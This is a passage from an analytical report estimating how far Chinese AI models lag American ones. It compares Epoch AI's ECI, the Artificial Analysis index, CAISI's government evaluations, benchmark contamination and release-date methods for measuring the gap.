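This result depends on a narrow margin. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.26 with an interval from 141.93 to 148.42, while o3 scored 146.76 with an interval from 144.48 to 148.80. The intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference between the scores is exactly 1.5 points. Had Epoch AI treated scores within 1.5 points as equal, the two models would have tied. Here is the lag on 31 December 2025 under different rules and with both editions of the scores:

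| Edition of the ECI | Scores count as equal within | Months since the last American model matched | Months since the first American model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition used for the US-China estimate | 1 point | 9.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5 (o3) |
| Edition used for the US-China estimate | 1.5 points | 8.5 (o3) | 5.7 (Grok 4) |
| September 2026 | 1 point | 8.5 (o3) | 6.7 (o3-pro) |
| September 2026 | no tie rule | 9.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5 (o3) |

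In the later edition, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 both come within one point of o3, so under Epoch AI's rule China had matched o3 by 6 November 2025. The claim that no Chinese model had caught up with o3 by the end of the year therefore relies on scores that Epoch AI has since revised, though it is still true that none had scored higher than o3.

Whichever rule is used, the lag was longer at the end of 2025 than on the day R1 was released, partly just because more time had passed since the last Chinese record. A fairer comparison is with 27 May 2025, the day before DeepSeek updated R1, when China had also gone some time without a new record. The lag then was 5.3 months counted from o1, the first American model ahead, and 8.4 months counted from o1-mini, the last one China had matched. Between that date and the end of December, the lag grew by anywhere from almost nothing to about three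 months.

The next Chinese record suggests that some of the reopening of the gap was real. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and it scored above o3-pro but below GPT-5 in the September 2026 edition. It came out 7.6 months after o3-pro and 5.7 months after GPT-5, so it was further behind at release than R1, which had been one to four months behind.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, the pseudonymous author scaling01 put its lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on an estimated ECI score. The shorter figures match the intervals between Kimi K3's release and those of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 (37 days earlier) and Claude Opus 4.8 (49 days earlier).

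Epoch AI's own score, published later, supports the longer lag. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, nearly two points above scaling01's preliminary estimate but still between the same two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). Interpolating between their release dates, 5 February and 5 March, gives a lag of 4.9 months. Across Kimi K3's 90% interval, from 154.7 to 159.7, the lag falls from 7.3 months to 3.8. The uncertainty is large, but even 3.8 months is more than twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

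Scaling01 estimated that China would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's trend gives a forecast of 8.6 months. China catches up as soon as any one of its developers does, so the 11-month figure either underestimates China or reflects doubt that Moonshot will keep up its pace.

### Why the two indices disagree

*GLM-5 Scales Up* describes the Artificial Analysis index as a weighted average of ten evaluations that focus on economically useful work. The index's designers choose the weights, and by scaling01's count, 58% of the total goes to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job in several steps. Because the weights are fixed, a gain of a few points on an easy test counts as much as the same gain on an equally weighted hard one. In the ECI, each test's influence depends instead on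 its fitted difficulty and slope.

Kimi K3's strengths suit the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests covered agentic tasks or vision, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmarks among them. In Epoch AI's run of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

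This explanation appears to be only a small part of the answer. The two indices correlate strongly, and scaling01 fitted a formula that converts a score on one into a score on the other. Given Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index, the formula predicts an ECI score of 158.3, only one point above the score Epoch AI later gave the model. With a score of 158.3, Kimi K3 would still fall between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would still be between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

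Most of the disagreement concerns the American models. Epoch AI's table includes OpenAI's Pro versions, which score higher than the standard ones. Without them, Kimi K3 would fall between GPT-5.4 (5 March) and GPT-5.5 (23 April), and its lag would be between 2.8 and 4.4 months. The rest of the disagreement comes from GPT-5.5, which scored 1.3 points above Kimi K3 on the ECI but must have scored below it on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 ranked third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-5.5 also removed from the ECI, the first American model above Kimi K3 is Claude Opus 4.8, and the lag is 1.6 months.

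Whether the lag is six weeks or five months depends largely on how good OpenAI's models were in the spring of 2026. The ECI is the better guide to the general lag because it reflects performance on hard mathematics and other tasks on which those models were strong. The Artificial Analysis index may be more relevant to a company that wants a coding assistant. Scaling01 describes it as a measure of everyday usefulness and finds that its rankings match users' experience well.

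The indices also disagreed about earlier Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 51 for GPT-5.2, then two months old, and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the ECI, GLM-5 fell between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which had come out about ten months earlier. OpenAI's models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Claude Opus 4.6 also led GLM-5 by almost nine ECI points.

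The lag estimates for GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, follow the same order, with a third estimate added. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, an American model with a comparable result on the Artificial Analysis index had come out about four months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about six months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of 6.9 to 8.3 months.

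The choice of index also affects forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, which could have slowed American gains as scores approached it. Scaling01 transformed the scores to remove that effect and still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had reached higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies. However, the late-2027 forecast extrapolates more than a year ahead from a short run of fast progress by the two Chinese companies that had improved most.

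Developers also have reasons to aim at a popular index. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that Z.ai's results on public indices directly affect its share price and help it raise capital. It also reports that many developers buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. That would raise a model's index score more than its general ability. The practice is common across the industry, so it shortens the measured lag only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it.

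An index has to change its tests as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. But replacing the tests makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Part of the 18-point American lead in late November therefore came from the new method. A comparison with the summer, when Kimi K3 ranked third, can't separate this effect from the progress of American models.

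The ECI can add new benchmarks without starting a new scale because its statistical fit links them to the old ones. This works only if both sets measure the same underlying ability. If the agentic tasks of 2026 require different skills from the exam questions of 2023, the 14-month lag in 2024 and the five-month lag in 2026 do not measure quite the same thing.

### A cyber result reported as a general one

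Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in "intelligence". The figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a separate index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on that index, matching the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. This backward-looking estimate covers only cybersecurity and does not directly measure general capability.

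Even within cybersecurity, results could support a claim of parity or of a wide American lead, depending on the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists results from Z.ai's own testing. On CyberGym, where models find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, where models try to attack hardened software, it scored 54.4%, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%. Still, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double the 24.4% that GLM-5.2 had scored about two months earlier.

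Combined indices can average out such differences, but they can't correct for questions that have leaked into training data. In an analysis that Hindustan Times described in June 2026, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with published questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Ihle suggested that Chinese developers may be fitting their models to published benchmarks, possibly without meaning to.

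## United States government tests with unpublished questions

Ihle found that Chinese models do worse on private questions. If that is right, the most informative tests are those that no developer has seen, and CAISI runs such tests. In the spring of 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

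CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

CAISI's official position is a reason to use its results. It runs every model with the same agent software and a fixed limit on text, and it has tested American models with their outer safety filters switched off, which the public cannot do. But the government that pays for the tests also wants American companies to win. When CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", although the scores were more mixed than that.

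### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

The September evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. CAISI found the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. It did not express the gap in months.

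In November CAISI tested Moonshot's new Kimi K2 Thinking. These are some of the scores that CAISI published in December, in per cent:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
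| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The first three benchmarks are agentic. In CVE-Bench, the model attacks web applications with known flaws; in Cybench, it breaks into programs to find hidden text; and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes real bugs in public software projects. The other four are exams. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and the two mathematics sets come from school competitions.

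V3.1 was less than one point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but 33.5 points behind on Cybench. Both Chinese models beat Opus 4 on GPQA and in mathematics but lost to it on all three agentic benchmarks. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on agentic work.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. This description is odd because those two domains had the largest gains in the table. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and got half as many SMT problems wrong, although the two models had the same Cybench score.

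### From scores to eight months

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and combined the results into a single score and a lag behind US models. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the new version. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles, and CAISI used its "semi-private" set, which a few outside parties may have seen.

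The table shows CAISI's scores in per cent. The last column is a calculation from them, explained below.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | Points added to GPT-5.5's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 7.8 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 0.7 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 3.4 |
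| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 0.5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 0.6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | | 46 | 6.6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 0.2 |

CAISI combined such results by fitting a one-parameter item response theory model to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

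GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 16 if the two errors are independent. In later assessments, CAISI describes the scale as multiplying the odds by 10 for every 400 points. By that definition, 200 points would multiply the odds by 3.16 instead of 3, and the ratio would be about 14.

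The gaps in benchmark scores imply a ratio smaller than 12.5 because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds, computed from the two percentages, are only about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. Suppose V4 Pro has a 95% chance on one task, 50% on another and 5% on a third, an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds by 12.5 on each task gives GPT-5.5 chances of 99.6%, 93% and 40%, an average of 77%. The odds computed from those averages differ by a factor of only 3.4.

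The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's finding that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. If GPT-5's score is also about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks, and the choice of tests can change the lag by much more.

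The table's last column shows how much each benchmark contributes to the gap. A one-parameter fit ranks models that take the same tasks by their weighted totals, so a weighted average of the percentages shows where the gap comes from. With CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5 averages 83% and V4 Pro 63%. The cyber set, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench account for 17.8 of those 20 points. The other six benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, account for about two.

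### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

DeepSeek's technical report showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI did not find those results false, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. It reached a different conclusion because it added benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out.

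CAISI's own scores can produce either answer. Here are the American leads over V4 Pro, in average percentage points, under different weightings:

| Tests counted | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally, as CAISI weights them | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Software, science and mathematics | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.8 | −1.6 |

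In science and mathematics, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Testing only those subjects would have produced a lag close to DeepSeek's figure of two months. Benchmark selection therefore explains most of the difference between the two figures, whether or not DeepSeek chose its benchmarks to look good.

CAISI could also have chosen its tests selectively, but it says it committed to its suite before seeing the results. That commitment protects the overall score from selection, but not CAISI's chart contrasting its benchmarks with DeepSeek's, which shows only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro trails.

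### Leaked questions or real weakness

V4 Pro may have done so much worse on some tests than on others because its training data contained questions from the public benchmarks. Selection does not explain the difference. Many people in the industry suspect something similar. An opinion piece, Semafor's *View*, likens benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. thezvi expects Kimi K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has an interest in this argument because it builds such tests.

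The software scores do not suggest that leaked questions raised V4 Pro's public scores more than those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench, and leaks could explain the wider gap. But GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. If leaks had raised V4 Pro's public scores more, it should have done worse than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, whereas it did slightly better.

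American models also rank differently on the two tests. When CAISI ran the tests again for its next assessment, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. This reversal alone is not enough to conclude that Anthropic trained on the answers.

And the widest gap of all, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. It consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. If public questions were what kept Chinese scores up, V4 Pro should have done well there. (Its score has a weakness of its own, because CAISI ran only a subset of the challenges and estimated the rest from the statistical fit.)

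A real weakness in the Chinese models on long or unfamiliar tasks fits these results better. Hacking challenges and PortBench both require many correct steps in a row, and ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles unlike ordinary training material. V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had also trailed American models most on agentic work. SWE-bench Verified is an apparent exception, because it is also agentic but V4 Pro scored close to the American models. Its problems come from 12 popular code repositories that are probably in every developer's training data, so the material may be familiar to models from both countries.

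This evidence does not rule out contamination. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, may have seen as many public questions as DeepSeek's model, and it has no ARC-AGI-2 score to compare. A better test would be to write new questions in the style of a public benchmark and see which model's score falls most.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed suite

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by even the older Opus 4.6.

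CAISI used separate fits to estimate that GLM-5.2 lagged American models by about six months overall and about four months in cyber tasks. American models had improved so quickly at cyber tasks that even a four-month lag meant a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, where a model turns a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

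The scores are weak evidence that the smaller gap for GLM-5.2, six months against V4 Pro's eight, reflects Chinese progress. The two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used to test both, and V4 Pro was ahead on two. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking challenges, with 39% against V4 Pro's partly estimated 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5.

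Between the two evaluations, CAISI added ExploitBench to the suite and dropped ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, which left four domains to share the weight. ARC-AGI-2 had contributed a third of GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro. Whether its removal shortened the lag depends on how GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored on the old and new tests, but neither evaluation's score tables include those models. The tables show how far GLM-5.2 was behind the newest American models, but the matches with earlier models that CAISI used to date the lag appear only in its charts.

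Small choices in how the tests are run also affect the scores. CAISI gave the models a mathematics prompt recommended by Z.ai because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is more than the differences between the leading models in mathematics. It also capped how much text a model could process, at one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges (a token is a short piece of text, and the model's own output counts in full). A model that needs more text to reach the same answer will look weaker than it would without a cap, although equal budgets are fair in one sense.

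### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. It covers only cyber tasks and does not include an estimate of the lag in months.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round of testing. The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, on any of the 41 tasks. The American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

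The institutes also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest models in earlier tests. The simulated network has no defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

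A rough minimum for the lag in writing exploits is probably 12 weeks. GPT-5.5 was 12 weeks old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and it had scored 41% on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 assessment, well above Kimi K3's 32%. The scores come from two rounds of testing, but GLM-5.2's own result changed by only about three points between them. This estimate does not measure Kimi K3's general ability. The institutes' combined score for its cyber ability also rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

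### Whether to trust the tester

Because PortBench's questions are unpublished, people outside CAISI would be unlikely to notice if the test happened to suit the habits of American models or contained faulty tasks. Publishing the questions would let outsiders check for these problems, but PortBench would then no longer be useful as a held-out test. CAISI partly addresses this by reproducing scores that anyone can check. Its results for GLM-5.2 matched Z.ai's own on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the low PortBench score. V4 Pro also did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an outside foundation.

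The decision to switch off American models' safety filters is open to dispute. CAISI wanted to measure what the models can do, and a model that refuses a hacking task would appear unable to do it. But customers who buy the public version get the filters, so the gap in cyber tasks between the products people can use may be smaller than the gap CAISI reports.

Political interest is harder to assess, but CAISI's findings do not all favour American companies. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Private estimates of the lag are no shorter than CAISI's six months. Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.2 about seven to eight months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind.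 If officials pressured CAISI to exaggerate the American lead, the effect on these figures was small.

The greater danger may be that officials decide which results to publish. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July. In August, members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped. By November, the Associated Press reported, the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it had no permanent leader, and its staff had been told to report informally to the White House.

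The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last CAISI published on a Chinese model. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI has since placed GLM-5.3 on its cyber index, but no comparable government result seems to be public.

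## Release dates and insiders' estimates

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a capability that an American developer showed first and count the days until a Chinese developer released something comparable. Anyone can check the dates, and the method needs no statistics. However, deciding what counts as comparable takes judgment, and each developer chooses its release dates for its own reasons.

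### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-known case. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose steadily with the computing time spent on each answer. It also gave scores for o1, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

DeepSeek (2024) announced the first Chinese response, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later, and *QwQ* (Willison, 2024) described it as clearly inspired by o1. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the full R1 and described its performance as on par with o1.

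The developers published these scores for their own models. AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors using a system similar to chess ratings.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | R1-Lite-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
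| MATH | 85.5% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | | 65.2% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,450 | | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

(The MATH scores for QwQ, R1 and the December version of o1 are for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.)

R1-Lite-Preview was clearly the same kind of model as o1-preview. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. DeepSeek had therefore reproduced what was new about o1 within ten weeks.

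It is less certain that R1-Lite-Preview had matched o1-preview. In DeepSeek's comparison on six benchmarks, R1-Lite-Preview was ahead on AIME, MATH and Codeforces, and behind on science questions, logic puzzles and a second coding test. Its AIME lead of 7.9 percentage points is about 1.2 problems on a 15-question paper. Its Codeforces lead was only 22 points, because the comparison used a rating of 1,428 for o1-preview, well above the 1,258 that OpenAI had published. Outsiders could not examine the model closely because DeepSeek offered it only on its website, with a limit of 50 messages a day.

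QwQ was easier to check, since anyone could download it. DeepSeek later listed it at 44.0% on AIME, a mathematics test, and 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, while Alibaba had reported 50.0% and 65.2%. DeepSeek was a competitor, but even on Alibaba's figures QwQ trailed o1-preview by eight points in science. On DeepSeek's figures, it trailed by 19 points in science and was roughly level in mathematics. One could say from these scores that China had caught up in competition mathematics in 76 days, but not in science.

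### What "on par with o1" rested on

The claim for R1 was better supported. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, compares R1 with o1 on many tests, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, also from DeepLearning.AI, counted five wins for R1 out of 11, with Codeforces included twice, as a rating and as a percentile. Most of the differences were a point or two. The larger ones favoured o1, which scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and 61.7% to 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing.

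DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Gaps of about a point therefore mean little. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the paper that paraphrases of questions published before 2024 may have reached the training data, although it had removed about six million suspect texts in mathematics alone.

R1 performed almost as well as o1 in independent evaluations. The two were almost tied in Arena's votes. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested both on a task in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came near the human level but did worse than o1, and it repeated failed combinations more often.

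Even if one accepts that R1 matched o1, release dates give several lags:

| Start of the count | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes o1's scores and releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| OpenAI releases o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| Date of the o1 version that DeepSeek used for comparison | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

The first count starts in September, when nobody outside OpenAI could use o1, but that month's scores show that the capability already existed. R1 beat those scores on AIME, MATH and Codeforces, tied on MMLU and lost on GPQA Diamond. The last two counts are flawed because they compare R1 with a model that OpenAI had kept improving, and whose Codeforces rating rose by almost 400 points between September and December. Interpolation on the ECI put R1's lag at 2.7 months, or about 82 days, roughly midway between the shortest and longest counts.

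R1 had clearly overtaken o1-preview by then. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives that model an ECI score of 134, about five points below R1.

### Two later pairs

A loose standard of "comparable" can shorten the measured lag, as it does for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, another DeepLearning.AI report, said that the updated model approached the performance of o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that counts as comparable, the lag is 42 days. Epoch AI also lists 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, and the lag from that date is 159 days.

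Neither count measures how long China took to match o3. The six-week lag is based on the claim that the updated R1 "approached" o3, but R1 was still five points below o3 on the ECI, or about four months of progress at the frontier's pace. Whether any Chinese model matched o3 by the end of 2025 depends on the edition of the index.

The second pair can be compared by a firmer standard, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their models had reached it. Willison (2025) reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that on 27 November, about four months later, DeepSeek released a specialist mathematics model that had reached gold on the same problems.

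The two results are not quite comparable, though. By November, the problems and their solutions had been public for four months, so DeepSeek had to rule out leaks that were not a concern in July. DeepSeek also released its model for anyone to download, whereas OpenAI had announced a result from an experimental model that it had not released. The Chinese lag would have been shorter if measured by public availability instead of announcement dates.

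The average lag in a list of such pairs will also usually understate the time a follower needs, because the list includes only capabilities that China has already matched. In April 2024, such a list would have left out GPT-4, which no Chinese model had yet matched on the ECI after almost 13 months. The bias is worst for recent capabilities, because only the quickest matches have had time to happen.

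### How long developers hold models back

Release dates also depend on how long each developer keeps a finished model to itself. If both countries' models were dated from the day they first worked, the lag would be the difference between those days. Release dates add the two holding times:

lag between releases = lag between finished models + follower's holding time − leader's holding time

If both developers hold their finished models for the same time before release, the lag between releases equals the lag between completion dates. If the American developer holds its model longer, the lag between releases is shorter. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a comparable model six months after an American one. If the American company waits three months before release and the Chinese company waits two weeks, the releases are three and a half months apart. If the American company later cuts its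 wait to one month, the lag between releases grows to five and a half months, although neither company's research has changed pace.

American labs have held models back long enough to affect a gap measured by release dates. OpenAI published o1's scores 84 days before releasing the model and announced o3 117 days before release. It had both models before announcing them, so these figures are minimums. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01, who cites Anthropic's documentation but cautions that the February version may have differed from the one announced.

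Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos, came out on 9 June with an ECI score about one point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. Dating this level of capability from Fable 5's release places it 105 days after Anthropic's staff could use it.

However, Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because it scored several points higher than Kimi K3. A hidden model with the top score affects the forward-looking lag first. It affects the backward-looking lag only when a Chinese model reaches its level and analysts have to choose a date for the hidden model.

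Scaling01 believes that American companies were holding back their best models in the summer of 2026 because the legal position of models with dangerous capabilities was uncertain, and that this was largely why Kimi K3 seemed to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models by September, when Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking. That is consistent with Scaling01's explanation, but also with two months of ordinary progress. Scaling01 also guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the true lag.

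Much less is known about how long Chinese developers wait before releasing a model, but the R1 paper offers some indirect evidence. The main training of R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and that of R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. The total is less than 12 days, not counting the earlier training of the base model. DeepSeek also tested R1 on programming problems collected up to January 2025, so it was still evaluating the model in the month of release. A short wait seems likely, but these training times do not show when the training finished.

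Chinese companies sometimes delay releases deliberately, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's weights, but that two-week delay was much shorter than the American ones described above. If it is typical of Chinese companies, release dates understate China's lag by between one and four months. This estimate rests on three American cases and hardly any Chinese ones, which is too few to use it as a correction.

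Whether to correct release dates for the delay between finishing a model and releasing it depends on the question. A company can buy only models that have been released, so the lag between releases is the relevant one. A government worried about what a laboratory could do with its own models, including speeding up its research, needs the lag between the dates the models were finished.

### What insiders have said

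Company insiders know things outsiders have to infer, such as when training ended and what is coming next. They also have reasons to make the lead sound large or small.

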